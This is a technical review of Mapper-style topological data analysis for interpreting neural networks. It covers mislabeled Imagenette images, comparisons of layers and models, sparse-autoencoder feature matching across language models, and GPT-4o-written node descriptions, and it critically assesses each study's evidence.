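The main image experiment used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with 12,894 training and 500 test images. One class is a dog breed, the English springer, and the others include tench (a fish), cassette players, churches, garbage trucks and gas pumps. Liu and colleagues took a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to choose between the ten classes. To build the neighbour graph, they took the strongest response in each of 2,048 channels across the image, reduced these values to 128 principal components, scaled the components to equal variance and then scaled each vector to length 1.

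Most of the springers were easy to classify. Two groups stood out because the background dominated the pictures, and a third contained ambiguous images. The springers' separation from the other classes means little, because the springer probability was one of the lenses and nothing else in the set looks much like a dog. The division within the springers is more informative, but Liu and colleagues identified these groups by eye and did not report how many images each contained or whether the network did worse on them. The groups suggest which backgrounds to test, but they don't show that the network relies on those backgrounds.

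The clearest discovery was seven pictures of cars mislabeled "cassette player", which appeared among the nodes for gas pumps. Liu and colleagues guess that the pictures came from sales listings that mentioned a cassette player. On average, their classifiers' predictions disagreed with the labels on only 1.3 of the seven, so checking the classification errors would have missed most of them. ResNet50 was probably trained on these pictures with the same labels, which may be why it repeated the mistake.

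There was no lens for cars because Imagenette has no car class. The pictures ended up near gas pumps because the hidden layer responds similarly to cars in both settings. Their placement therefore depended largely on the neighbour graph, and the output alone would have looked unremarkable.

To test whether the finding was stable, Liu and colleagues trained 100 classifiers and built a graph for each. They counted the problem as detectable if most of the seven pictures were in one connected part of the graph, close together, and had some neighbours from another class. All 100 graphs met these criteria. All seven pictures qualified in 74 graphs, six in another 22, and four or five in the remaining four. None of 10,000 random groups of seven images met the criteria.

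This evidence is weaker than it looks. If only the last layer changed between runs, all 100 graphs started from much the same links between neighbours, so the pictures were unlikely to separate. Random groups are also a weak baseline, because seven similar pictures of cars will lie close together in almost any sensible arrangement. Comparing the seven pictures with other groups of seven near neighbours would show how unusual it is for such a group to sit beside another class. The practical result still holds, since anyone can look at the seven pictures and see that the labels are wrong.

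### Finding errors automatically

GTDA can also rank images by how suspicious their predictions are. It spreads the known labels along the links between images, with a weight that halves at each step. An image's estimated error is the share of label weight reaching it that disagrees with its predicted class. An image that the network classifies as a springer would have a high estimated error if most of the labelled images around it were gas pumps.

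On an artificial data set with three classes, this estimate separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.87 for the model's own uncertainty (1 minus its highest probability). For a model that predicts harmful mutations in the gene BRCA1, the figures were 0.90 and 0.66. But the estimate uses known labels, unlike the model's uncertainty, so a simple vote among the nearest labelled neighbours would be a fairer comparison. It would also show whether the splitting and merging improve the estimate.

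*Fibres of Failure* (2018) had already used Mapper to sort a handwritten-digit classifier's mistakes into types. GTDA has the advantage of being able to suggest errors among unlabelled images, provided labelled ones are nearby. In Purdue University's *The mind's eye of a neural network system*, Gleich recommends the tool for any high-stakes decision by a neural network. The experiments support using it to choose which images a person should then check. The method's developers acknowledge that users have to tune its settings and look for interesting structures by hand.

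### The comparison with standard Mapper

Liu and colleagues also ran standard Mapper on Imagenette. They used the ten logits as lenses, with ten intervals per lens and 10% overlap. They chose logits over probabilities because softmax pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1. The graph had ten large components, one per class, and no obvious subgroups. About 28% of the images fell into tiny components or counted as noise, so the graph gave no useful information about them.

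Part of this failure comes from the clustering radius. The vectors have length 1, so no two of them can be more than 2 apart, yet the DBSCAN radius was 3. DBSCAN therefore puts all the images in a box into one cluster, or treats them all as noise if there are too few, so it could not have separated two kinds of springer within the same box. The result shows how badly ten lenses fragment the data, but a smaller radius might have revealed subgroups in the fuller boxes.

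GTDA has biases of its own, which show up in its graph comparing the older network AlexNet with ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet data set. The graph uses 1,000 class probabilities from each network as lenses and covers 1.33 million images with 63,239 nodes and 59,881 edges, in 3,395 separate components. A graph with that many nodes and components but no loops would have 59,844 edges, 37 fewer, so this one has only 37 independent loops.

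GTDA repeatedly cuts pieces in two with a 1% overlap, which tends to produce trees. The extra edges from step 6 mostly join separate groups, so they rarely close a loop. A GTDA graph would therefore be unlikely to show a circle of fur, ears and eyes like the one in InceptionV1, even if the activations formed one.

The graph is also unlikely to have a single dog region. It has about 3.5 components per class, so if the 118 breeds are typical, they make up roughly 400 components. Each breed has its own lens, and GTDA cuts wherever one breed's probability falls and another's rises. Replacing the breed probabilities with their sum would remove those cuts and make dog images more likely to stay together.

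Liu and colleagues closely examined the screwdriver, hook and desktop computer classes in these ImageNet graphs. AlexNet tended to recognize a screwdriver only if both its handle and its tip were clearly visible, while ResNet-50 also recognized partial views. The neighbour graph came from ResNet-50 alone, so the comparison shows where the two models' predictions differ on ResNet-50's map of the images, but not how AlexNet arranges screwdrivers, or dogs, in its own hidden layers.

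### Dog information that the output discards

A class score can only reflect what the network uses to choose between its classes. The ten Imagenette probabilities depend only on the differences between ten logits, which amount to nine independent numbers. The hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions, so an activation vector can move in at least 2,039 independent directions without changing any probability. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least 1,049 such directions remain.

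Some of those directions probably carry information about dogs. The ResNet50 in the Imagenette experiment had learned to distinguish 118 breeds, and retraining changed only its last layer. But the new output has only one dog class, so a pug and a springer might both get a springer probability near 1 even though their activation vectors still differ by breed. The hidden layer can make distinctions that the output doesn't, since it grouped the cars without any output for cars.

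The clustering can recover some of this information, just as it separated heads from legs with equal dog scores in the eight-image example. This depends on GTDA's neighbour graph coming from the hidden layer. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* instead describes the input graphs as coming from the output vectors. If that were true of the image experiments, the pug and the springer would be neighbours whenever their probabilities matched, and the graph could not separate them.

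Even with hidden-layer neighbours, GTDA is least sensitive to differences among the dogs that the network is surest about. It splits a piece only if some class value varies by more than 0.001 within it. Two kinds of springer with the same probabilities will separate only if no chain of neighbours connects them, and with five links per image, a few intermediate pictures are enough to keep them together. GTDA shows the finest detail near the boundaries between classes, which is more useful for finding mistakes than for learning how the network represents an ordinary dog.

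One way around this is to add a lens from the hidden layer. For the BRCA1 model, Liu and colleagues used the first two principal components of the data in the neighbour graph alongside the two class probabilities, so the method could also cut where the predictions were constant. For dogs, one could compute principal components from the dog images alone, so that differences between dogs and trucks don't take up the first few.

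Other information is lost before the last hidden layer. For example, InceptionV1 combines its responses to left-facing and right-facing dog heads. A lens made from the output can still help to study an earlier layer, because each image has one final dog score, which can be paired with its activations from any layer. Slicing by that score and clustering on the earlier layer's activations could put left-facing and right-facing heads in separate nodes, even though the network assigns them the same class.

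## Comparing features across layers and networks

Following a dog feature across layers or networks requires comparing points in representation spaces whose coordinates don't correspond. Channel 40 of one layer has no special relation to channel 40 of the next. Two networks that start training from different random weights can learn the same detectors in different channels, because reordering a layer's channels doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The number of dimensions can also differ. If an early layer has 64 channels and a late one has 512, the inner product of a direction from one and a vector from the other is undefined.

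A dog axis therefore has meaning only in its own space. Suppose a second network responds to the eight images from the earlier example with the same two numbers in the opposite order. The dogs are now at (3, 4), (3, 6), (−3, 4) and (−3, 6), and the other images are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The first network's dog axis, (1, 0), now gives both heads a score of 3 and both legs a score of −3, with the other images in between. It no longer separates dogs from other images, even though the images are the same distances apart in both networks.

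There are three ways around this problem: using a lens that exists in every space, building a new dog axis in each space with the same method, and matching nodes by the images they contain.

### Lenses that exist in every space

The norm has the same formula in every layer. Reordering the channels doesn't change it, so the two networks in the example would give identical Mapper graphs with a norm lens.

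The typical norm of activations and distance between them vary from layer to layer, so the settings have to vary too. Purvine and colleagues used clustering radii from 4.22 to 8.71 for random patches in six layers of ResNet-18. The cover also divides each layer's own range of norms, so the twentieth of 40 intervals contains responses of medium strength in any two layers, but not necessarily to the same images.

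A lens can instead use one fixed value per image, such as the network's final dog score. Each image then has the same lens value in both graphs, so each slice contains the same images and only the clustering can make the graphs differ. But the shared values also make the graphs look alike. If both graphs are chains from low to high dog scores, the lens alone may explain the similarity.

### The same recipe in each space

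The difference of class means requires only labelled images, so one can compute it separately in each space. In the second network above, the average dog is at (0, 5) and the average other image is at (0, 1). The difference, (0, 4), points along the new axis. Taking each dog's inner product with this difference and dividing by the difference's length, 4, gives scores of 4 and 6, as in the first network.

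This works whenever one space is a rotated, reflected or reordered copy of the other. If y = Qx + c, where Q is such a transformation, the new axis is Qw and the new average is Qμ + c. The inner product in the dog score is then

⟨Q(x − μ), Qw⟩ = ⟨x − μ, w⟩

so every image keeps its score. If the second space also stretches some directions more than others, the scores can change, and so can the order of the images.

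One could compare the two networks by correlating their dog scores for the same new dog images. Including other images would make a high correlation less informative, because both axes were built from the same labels and should score dogs higher than other images. Those labels don't determine which dogs should score highest. Even if the scores correlate among dogs, both axes might be responding to something else in the images, such as grass.

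### Matching nodes by their images

If both networks process the same images, one can compare nodes by the images they contain and ignore the coordinates. Suppose a node in one graph contains 40 images, a node in the other contains 50, and 30 images are in both. Together they contain 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different images, so their Jaccard index is 30/60 = 0.5.

Whether 0.5 is high depends on the data. Two random groups of 40 and 50 from 5,000 images would share 0.4 images on average. But if both nodes contain only dogs and the data set has 100 dogs, random groups of those sizes would share 20 images on average, giving an index of about 20/70, or 0.29. An index near 0.29 suggests both networks separate dogs from other images, and a clearly higher one suggests they also group the same kinds of dog together.

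The index also falls when nodes differ in size. If one network has 400 dogs in a single node and another divides them into ten nodes of 40, the large node has an index of only 0.1 with each small node, even though it contains all of them. It therefore helps to also report the share of each node's images that appear in the other. In the example with 30 shared images, these shares are 75% for the smaller node and 60% for the larger.

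### Layers and training runs of ResNet-18

Purvine and colleagues compared layers by eye, using the CIFAR-10 graphs described earlier. Classes separated most clearly in the last layers. The researchers tuned the settings by hand and used 40 intervals, 25% overlap and a minimum of five points for DBSCAN in all the graphs.

They also tested whether the branches survive small changes to the images by adding random noise to every pixel and rebuilding the last layer's graphs with the same clustering radius. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the graphs much the same, but the classes increasingly merged as the noise increased. Graphs made from five foreground patches per image still had clear branches at a standard deviation of 0.3. This is evidence that the branches don't depend on tiny details of the images, although the researchers judged the graphs by eye.

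To see whether the branches appear in other networks, they ran 13,000 ImageNet images from ten classes through ResNet-18, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and AlexNet. The graphs of each network's last layer had similar branches. Several architectures therefore separate classes near the output, but showing that they subdivide a class in the same way would require matching the images in the branches.

For a numerical comparison, Purvine and colleagues used persistent homology, which links points within a certain distance of each other and records when separate pieces, loops and cavities appear and disappear as that distance grows. On the noisy circle from the first example, the loop appears at a distance of roughly 0.03, when neighbouring points link up, and disappears at about 1.7, when triangles of linked points fill the middle. A persistence diagram plots these two distances as one point. The large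 gap between them indicates that the loop is a major part of the shape.

The researchers made a diagram for each layer from 1,000 test images, using the patch with the largest norm in each image. They compared the diagrams using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two diagrams onto lines at many angles and measures how far the points of one have to move to match the other. The distances between layers formed a grid-like pattern. An earlier study found a similar pattern with another measure and attributed it to the shortcuts that carry information past some of ResNet's layers.

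Purvine and colleagues repeated this for 100 networks with different random starting weights. A layer's distances to the other layers of its own network had an average correlation of about 0.91 with its distances to the layers of a different network. They conclude that the shapes of the point clouds don't depend on the training run.

That conclusion is broader than the result supports. Doubling all the activations in a layer doubles every distance in its diagram, so part of the pattern may reflect the typical size of activations at each depth unless they are rescaled first. Testing networks with untrained weights would show how much of the correlation comes from the architecture alone. The diagrams also don't record which images form a piece or loop, so two networks could have identical diagrams even if dog images are in completely different places.

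The distance also failed a sensitivity test. Purvine and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer and checked when the altered layer's distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between training runs. That point depended heavily on the layer's depth. A dog axis is only one direction among hundreds, so a network could lose it without noticeably changing this distance.

### A distance between Mapper graphs

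In *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations*, Zhou, Jenne and colleagues replaced comparison by eye with a distance based on the contents of the nodes. Each graph is represented as a collection of overlapping groups of images, and the distance measures the least change needed to turn one collection into the other.

Each node receives a weight, which is larger if it contains more images and if those images also appear in other nodes. A matching ξ divides the weight of every node in one graph among the nodes of the other. If ξ(y, y′) is the amount that goes from node y to node y′, the distance d is given by

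d² = min Σ cost(y, y′) ξ(y, y′)

where the minimum is over all ways of dividing the weight. In the simplest version, with every image counting equally, the cost is proportional to the number of images that are in one node but not the other. For the nodes of 40 and 50 images that share 30, this number is 10 + 20 = 30.

Unlike the Jaccard index, this cost isn't adjusted for size. Two five-image nodes that share no images have a cost of only 10, so they look like a better match than the pair that shares half its images. Small nodes have little weight, which limits the effect, but the distance can still reflect changes in node size as well as content.

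Zhou and colleagues used the same network, images, lens and cover settings as Purvine and colleagues, and measured the distance from layers 4, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 15 to layer 16. They expected the distance to shrink with depth, as the network gets better at separating the classes. With the simple cost, the distance generally shrank for both random and foreground patches.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two costs based on paths through the graph. These consider how far an image's own nodes are from the node in question, with longer steps between nodes that overlap less. With both costs, the distance rose sharply at layer 14. They argue that the simple cost is better because whether nodes overlap at all matters more than how much. But the rise remains unexplained, and the simple cost is also the one that agrees with their hypothesis. The claim that layers steadily approach the final arrangement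 therefore depends on which cost one uses.

The matching may be more useful than the distance because it shows where each group of images goes. Zhou and colleagues transferred the colours of single-class nodes in layer 15 to the best-matching nodes in layer 16. Many nodes received the colour of their own class, and two whole branches carried over. The researchers describe this agreement from the pictures and give no percentage. The same procedure could trace the two arms of the deer and horse split back to earlier layers.

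When patches are chosen at random, the same photograph may contribute an ear in one layer and a lawn in another. This could obscure a dog feature in early layers, but it matters less in late ones, where each patch draws on much of a small CIFAR-10 image. Choosing the same position in the photograph in every layer would reduce the problem.

If two graphs come from different images, the images need matching too, and the result can be ambiguous. In a toy example with four nodes in one graph and three in the other, Zhou and colleagues ran this fuller matching from 20 random starting points. The two best solutions, with distances of 0.108 and 0.137, paired some nodes differently because part of the graph was nearly symmetrical. If a graph has similar branches for cats and dogs, such a method might match one network's dog branch to the other's cat branch.

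Resolution also affects the distance. Zhou and colleagues applied it to graphs of the same three-dimensional model of an armadillo at four resolutions, with 506, 147, 54 and 23 nodes. The distance from the finest graph grew as the graphs became coarser. When two layers give graphs with very different numbers of nodes, some of the distance between them may come from the difference in resolution.

The researchers also cite earlier work that used Mapper graphs to study activations during adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. This distance would suit a comparison of an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, because both can process the same photographs. The researchers' own tests on activations covered only the layers of ResNet-18.

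### Maps from one layer to the next

A network computes each layer from the one before, but matching by shared images doesn't use this computation. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) uses it to link the layers directly. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The method starts from the output and works backwards.

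1. Cover the output values with overlapping sets.
2. For each set, find the points in the last hidden layer that the network sends into it, and divide them into connected pieces.
3. Repeat this for each piece, one layer further back, until the input.
4. In every layer, make each piece a node and link the pieces that overlap. Groups of three or more that overlap form triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents.
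5. Map each piece to the piece in the next layer that it came from.

For a network with a single output, such as a dog score, this amounts to running Mapper in every layer with the output as the lens. Each piece maps to exactly one piece in the next layer, so pieces can merge in later layers but never split.

In the eight-image example, suppose the network's last step outputs the first coordinate. With the interval from 3.5 to 6 and a joining distance of 3, the output has one cluster containing all four dogs. The layer before it has two clusters, heads and legs. Both map to the output's single cluster, so the last step has merged them.

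Paluzo-Hidalgo applies persistent homology to these structures in two ways. Layer persistence keeps the layer fixed and increases the scale, while MLP persistence keeps the scale fixed and records when pieces and loops appear or disappear from layer to layer. A stability theorem limits how much the choice of sets in the first step can change layer persistence. If two families of covers of the output fit inside each other after a change of scale of at most η, the persistence diagrams in each layer differ by at most η. The theorem doesn't apply to retraining the network or using different images.

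Another result is that if a flat boundary separates two classes in a layer, some cover gives a graph in which they form disconnected parts. The reverse doesn't hold. In the earlier example with dogs surrounded by other images, a cover with small enough sets would also put the two classes in disconnected parts, although no flat boundary separates them. Disconnected parts are therefore not evidence that a dog axis exists.

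Finding the exact pieces is usually impractical because a layer's computation generally has no inverse. Paluzo-Hidalgo developed an algorithm that avoids constructing them, and reports using it to identify redundant layers and important changes of shape in tests on artificial and medical data. Most Mapper programs approximate the pieces by clustering. Images from one cluster can then end up in several clusters of the next layer, so the rule against splitting is no longer guaranteed to hold.

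This approach could show at which layer a perceptron merges different kinds of dog. It doesn't extend to two separately trained networks, because neither computes its activations from the other's.

### Two graphs side by side

Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, present a visual tool that can compare any two networks, layers or stages of training, as long as they process the same inputs. It links nodes in the two graphs that share inputs and weights each link by the Jaccard index. It then draws the graphs so that strongly linked nodes have similar positions, and clusters the combined graph to find matching regions. The tool sorts the matches into five patterns, which for dogs would look like this:

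- One-to-one: a connected group of dog nodes in one graph matches one in the other.
- Fan-out: one group of dogs matches several, such as terriers and hounds.
- Fan-in: several groups of dogs match a single group.
- Crossing: several groups on each side match in a partly overlapping way.
- Vanishing or appearing: a group exists in only one graph.

The first case study uses BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers, and the much smaller BERT-Tiny, which has two. Yan and colleagues trained both to classify the meaning of words, mostly prepositions, in a set of 4,872 examples with 57 categories. They used the norm as the lens, with 50 intervals and 50% overlap. Matching by shared words is possible even though BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers and BERT-Tiny's have 128.

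Between the second and sixth rounds of training, BERT-base separated two meanings of "like" that had formed one group, and its accuracy on those examples rose from 64.5% to 100%. In layer 3, groups mostly contained a single word regardless of its meaning, while in layer 12 they followed the meaning categories. After all six rounds, BERT-Tiny still mixed three meanings of "like" in one region and classified 58% of those examples correctly, compared with 100% for BERT-base. The accuracy figures don't come from the graphs, so they are a useful check on them, but they are weaker evidence if the models were trained on the same examples.

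The matches depend on how much weight the clustering gives to links within each graph. The default setting gave 78 matches and divided one group from the second round into seven parts. When Yan and colleagues increased the weight of links within that group's graph, the seven parts became one. The number of fan-outs therefore depends partly on the settings. A vanishing group is also weak evidence that a network lacks a feature, since DBSCAN may have split the group or labeled its points as noise.

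The second case study compares images and captions in CLIP, a model trained to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space. Here the coordinates do correspond, but images and captions can still be arranged differently. Yan and colleagues used 5,000 photographs, each with the best-matching of its five captions. The lens was the distance between an image and its caption, so each pair had the same value in the image graph and the caption graph. Both graphs were chain-like, which was likely given the shared lens.

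The tool found 24 matches, including eight one-to-one, five fan-in, six fan-out and three vanishing. One crossing involved pictures of women, of fire hydrants, and of women with fire hydrants. The image graph grouped the pictures containing both with the women, while the caption graph grouped them with the hydrants. Two graphs could also group a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee differently, so both might have a clear dog region but include different pictures in it.

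Yan and colleagues tried the tool with four doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, none of whom knew Mapper graphs. Each had a 15-minute tutorial, 30 minutes with the tool and a 15-minute interview. All five found the aligned layout useful for spotting matches, though one initially assumed that the positions of nodes showed how close clusters were. Opinions on the detailed view of each match were mixed. The study collected first impressions and didn't test whether participants reached correct conclusions about a network.

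### Matching learned directions without a lens

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared language models using the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned for each one. They paired directions that respond to the same text, without using Mapper or a lens. For example, a direction in one model and a direction in another are likely to be paired if both respond strongly to "dog", "puppy" and "leash" and weakly to other words.

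The researchers found the pairs by running the same text through both models and matching each direction with the one in the other model whose responses correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common, and cases where several directions matched the same one. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

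They then asked whether the paired directions have similar relations to each other in the two models. For example, the direction for "puppy" might be closer to "kitten" than to "truck" in both. One measure, RSA, lists the distances between each pair of directions in each model and correlates the two lists. The other, SVCCA, finds the combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that correlate best and averages their correlations. Neither measure changes if one space is rotated.

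Features in layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. Their RSA score was only 0.195, against about 0.0004 for random pairs. The detailed distances between features therefore agree much less than the SVCCA score suggests. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had an SVCCA score of 0.3 in layer 25, with only 7% of the feature pairs kept.

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of directions that respond to words from one category. The table gives SVCCA scores for two pairs of middle layers, one from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and the other from Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The shuffled scores come from pairing the same directions at random.

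| Category | Pythia, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Only the result for countries in Gemma could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). None of these categories is specific to animals, and "nature", probably the closest, has some of the lowest scores. The scores also cover only directions that survived the filtering, so they show that the models share some structure but not necessarily most of it.

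For dogs, this method could show that a particular direction in each model responds to the same words, whereas a Mapper match can show only that two nodes contain the same inputs, whatever the reason. But a direction that responds to the word "dog" may track the word more than the animal. The method also needs models that divide text into the same tokens, because it compares responses token by token.

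When a direction in one model has no match in another, the reason is hard to determine. Lan and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Leask and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, which found that a notable share of directions is specific to one autoencoder. Two models might therefore represent dogs in the same way, even though their autoencoders divide that representation into different directions. Some newer autoencoders learn directions for several models together, so the directions don't have to be matched afterward.

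### Carrying the dog axis across

A more direct test would map the dog axis from one network to another. Using only images without dogs, it would fit a matrix M and a vector c so that y ≈ Mx + c, where x and y are the same image's activation vectors in the first and second networks. If d is the first network's mean activation vector for dog images minus its mean for other images, then Md is the corresponding change in the second network. The cosine between Md and the second network's own difference of means measures how well the two directions agree.

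Close agreement would be good evidence of a shared feature, because no dog images were used to compute M. One could then move the second network's activations along Md and check whether the probability of the dog breeds rises, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did within a single network. Lan and colleagues similarly suggest that directions that steer one model's output might transfer to another through a suitable transformation.

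Poor agreement would be less conclusive, because some directions may vary only among dogs, and images without dogs can't determine how M should map those directions. Including images of wolves, foxes and cats would help. The dog images should also have varied backgrounds, because if d mixes dogs with grass, the direction M maps it to will too.

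## Graphs of texts and of learned features

In the image graphs described so far, each point is a photograph or a patch of one. The points can also be words, as in the comparison of BERT-base and BERT-Tiny, or whole texts. Each node then contains words or texts to which the model responds similarly. Other researchers have used learned directions, or features, as the points, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, so each node in their graphs contains features.

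In a graph of texts, the dog feature's location is the region that contains texts about dogs. In a graph of features, it is the neighbourhood of directions that respond to dogs. Suppose a model has a "dog" direction, (1, 0), and a "barking" direction, (0, 1). A graph that compares directions would probably put them in different nodes because they are perpendicular. But a text that activates both at a strength of 3 has the activation vector (3, 3), a single point in one region. Finding a dog region therefore doesn't locate the directions involved, which can lie far apart.

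### Words in BERT

In *TopoAct*, Rathore and colleagues also made graphs of the language model BERT, in which each point is a word in context. In *Explainable Mapper*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) describe one branch where the contexts of water-related words shift from the sea to the kitchen, such as olive oil in a pan.

Some of the same researchers followed it in 2023 with *TopoBERT*, a tool for exploring how BERT's word vectors change during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). One path in its graphs ran from words at the start of a sentence to words further in. Elsewhere, identical words clustered together even though their meanings differed. A node containing only occurrences of "dog" might likewise reflect the spelling rather than the animal, and sentences about hot dogs would be an easy way to check.

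### Tweets that annotators disagree about

Rair and colleagues' study of offensive tweets, mentioned earlier, is the most detailed test of Mapper on whole texts. Its data set, MD-Offense, has 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US presidential election and racial justice. Five American annotators labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and the majority decided its label. Rair and colleagues treated disagreement between annotators as a measure of ambiguity, so a tweet with a three-to-two vote counts as highly ambiguous.

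They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on the majority labels and recorded, for each test tweet, the vector of 1,024 numbers from which the model computes its prediction. The model agreed with the majority on 95.4% of the unanimous tweets, 82.2% of those split four to one, and 61.5% of those split three to two. Some of that drop comes from the labels, since changing a single vote would reverse a three-to-two majority.

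Rair and colleagues made a separate graph for each combination of agreement level and lens. The six lenses were the position along the line between the two class averages, the first principal component, the norm, the largest cosine distance to any training tweet, and the positions along two random directions. All the graphs used 40 intervals with 30% overlap. They clustered the tweets with HDBSCAN, which adapts to the local density instead of using one fixed radius like DBSCAN, and allowed clusters of as few as two tweets.

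They measured purity for each connected component, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, rather than for each node. A component's purity is the share of its tweets that have its most common label, and a tweet that appears in two nodes counts twice. The table gives the percentage of components with a purity of at least 90%, first by the annotators' majority label and then by the model's prediction. The last column gives the percentage of components whose most common label and most common prediction agree. All figures are averages over the six lenses.

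| Votes | Pure by annotators' label | Pure by prediction | Label and prediction agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 31.5% | 98.0% | 77.7% |
| 4 to 1 | 54.8% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| 5 to 0 | 81.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

Nearly all of the ambiguous tweets lie not between the two classes but in components where the model assigns every tweet to the same class, even though the annotators' labels are mixed. Rair and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. In one example, a tweet accuses Florida's governor of trying to kill people. Three of the five annotators found it offensive, but the model was 96.4% confident that it wasn't. In the principal-component graph of the ambiguous tweets, only one component changes gradually from "not offensive" to "offensive", through a few mixed nodes.

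The high purity by prediction is partly expected, because the model computes its predictions from the same vectors that form the graph. Two tweets with nearly identical vectors therefore almost always get the same prediction, and a component can mix predictions only if a chain of tweets crosses the boundary between the classes. The 98% means few such chains exist, either because fine-tuning moved most tweets away from the boundary or because the clustering removed the tweets near it.

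With the line between class averages as the lens, HDBSCAN removed 26.6% of the most ambiguous tweets as noise after fine-tuning. Among tweets with four votes to one, the share rose from 9.5% before fine-tuning to 27.4% after it. Rair and colleagues suggest that, with this lens, HDBSCAN is most likely to drop ambiguous tweets and those near the boundary. If so, the graphs leave out many of the tweets that would show a gradual transition. With the norm as the lens, HDBSCAN removed only 5.6% of the most ambiguous tweets, and every component was still pure by prediction, so the removal of tweets can't explain the whole result.

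Purity by annotators' label also depends on how common offensive tweets are. They make up 45.1% of the most ambiguous test tweets but only 21.1% of the unanimous ones. If labels were assigned at random at these rates, a group of five tweets would be completely pure about 7% of the time in the ambiguous set and 31% of the time in the unanimous set. Some of the rise from 31.5% to 81.8% would occur even if the model ignored the content of the tweets. Shuffling the labels, as suggested for Goldfarb's graph, would show how much.

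### One class in several pieces

UMAP drew the offensive tweets as one compact cluster, while Mapper spread them over several regions. Rair and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning divides each class into separate, non-convex regions, and that this helps explain why linear probes often fail.

The graphs don't establish this. In the example with eight images, a joining distance of 2.5 put dog heads and dog legs in separate pieces, even though one straight line separated all the dogs from the other images. Offensive tweets in ten separate components could likewise all lie on one side of a hyperplane. The number of components also depends on the settings. When Rair and colleagues used more than 50 intervals, the graphs broke into many small pieces, and with fewer than 30 the graphs lost detail. A direct test would be to train a linear probe on the same vectors and check whether it fails on the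 tweets in the smaller components.

One of the two random directions gave more label-pure components than the line between the class averages, with 95.2% against 82.9% for unanimous tweets and 79.2% against 50.0% for tweets labelled by a four-to-one vote. A random direction contains no information about offensiveness, so the clustering must have separated the classes. Likewise, a clean dog region in a graph built with a dog axis doesn't show that the axis was a good lens.

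The near-perfect purity by prediction doesn't hold for every model. Rair and colleagues repeated the analysis on five others and reported the same pattern, but only 54% to 69% of BERT-Base's components were pure by prediction, depending on the level of agreement. The range was 63% to 67% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. BERT-Base's accuracy was within about two percentage points of RoBERTa-Large's on all three sets, so a model can classify tweets about equally well without such clear gaps between its classes.

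The equivalent for dogs would be a set of pictures that people disagree about, such as wolf hybrids. Colouring the graph by the share of people who see a dog in each picture would show any disagreement inside the dog region, which could look sharply defined if the graph were coloured only by the network's own labels.

### Letting a language model explain the nodes

Someone still has to read the texts in each node and work out what they have in common. *Explainable Mapper*, by Yan and colleagues, gives part of this work to the language model GPT-4o. The paper calls the model's roles "agents", but each follows a fixed prompt and doesn't plan its own steps. The points are words in context, and the lens is the norm. For a node, the process works as follows.

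1. GPT-4o reads the node's words and sentences, then writes a short description and three keywords.
2. It writes five variants of each sentence, with small changes to the context but not to the word under study.
3. The program computes the word's new activation vector in each variant. It keeps a variant only if this vector is closer to the node's vectors, on average, than those vectors are to each other.
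4. GPT-4o describes the remaining variants using the same prompt.
5. A small language model turns both descriptions into vectors. Their cosine similarity is the consistency score.

The score measures whether the description stays the same when the sentences change slightly. The researchers acknowledge that a stable description can still be wrong. For example, the description "Words in sentences about countries" might get a high score for almost any node in a graph made from an encyclopedia of countries.

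Step 3 also discards useful evidence. If GPT-4o correctly describes a node as "pet dogs", changing "she fed the dog" to "she ate the hot dog" should move the vector for "dog" out of the node, and new sentences about pet dogs should land in it. Counting how often each happens would test the description directly, whereas the consistency score uses only variants that stay in the node.

Another part of the tool comes closer to such a test by changing a sentence in small steps and following a word's vector through the graph. Yan and colleagues tried this with "about" in BERT-base, which they had fine-tuned to classify the meanings of prepositions. GPT-4o wrote 13 sentences leading from one use of the word to another. The vector moved from a component for approximate amounts ("about 20 minutes") to one for topics when the sentence changed to one about a car repair. It moved again when "thoughts"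 about something became "doubts". These jumps show which changes affect the model's representation of the word, at least for this one chain of sentences. The program assigns each new vector to the nearest existing node or edge, so it can't reveal a part of the space that the original data missed.

### What the explanations found

The same fine-tuned model separates the meanings of "since" across its layers. In layer 1, uses that refer to time share nodes with uses that give a reason. In layer 6, the uses lie along a path from one meaning to the other, and in layer 12 they form separate components, together with other words that have the same labels. Fine-tuning trained the model to make this distinction, so the separation in the last layer is expected. The path in layer 6 is more informative because it shows an intermediate stage.

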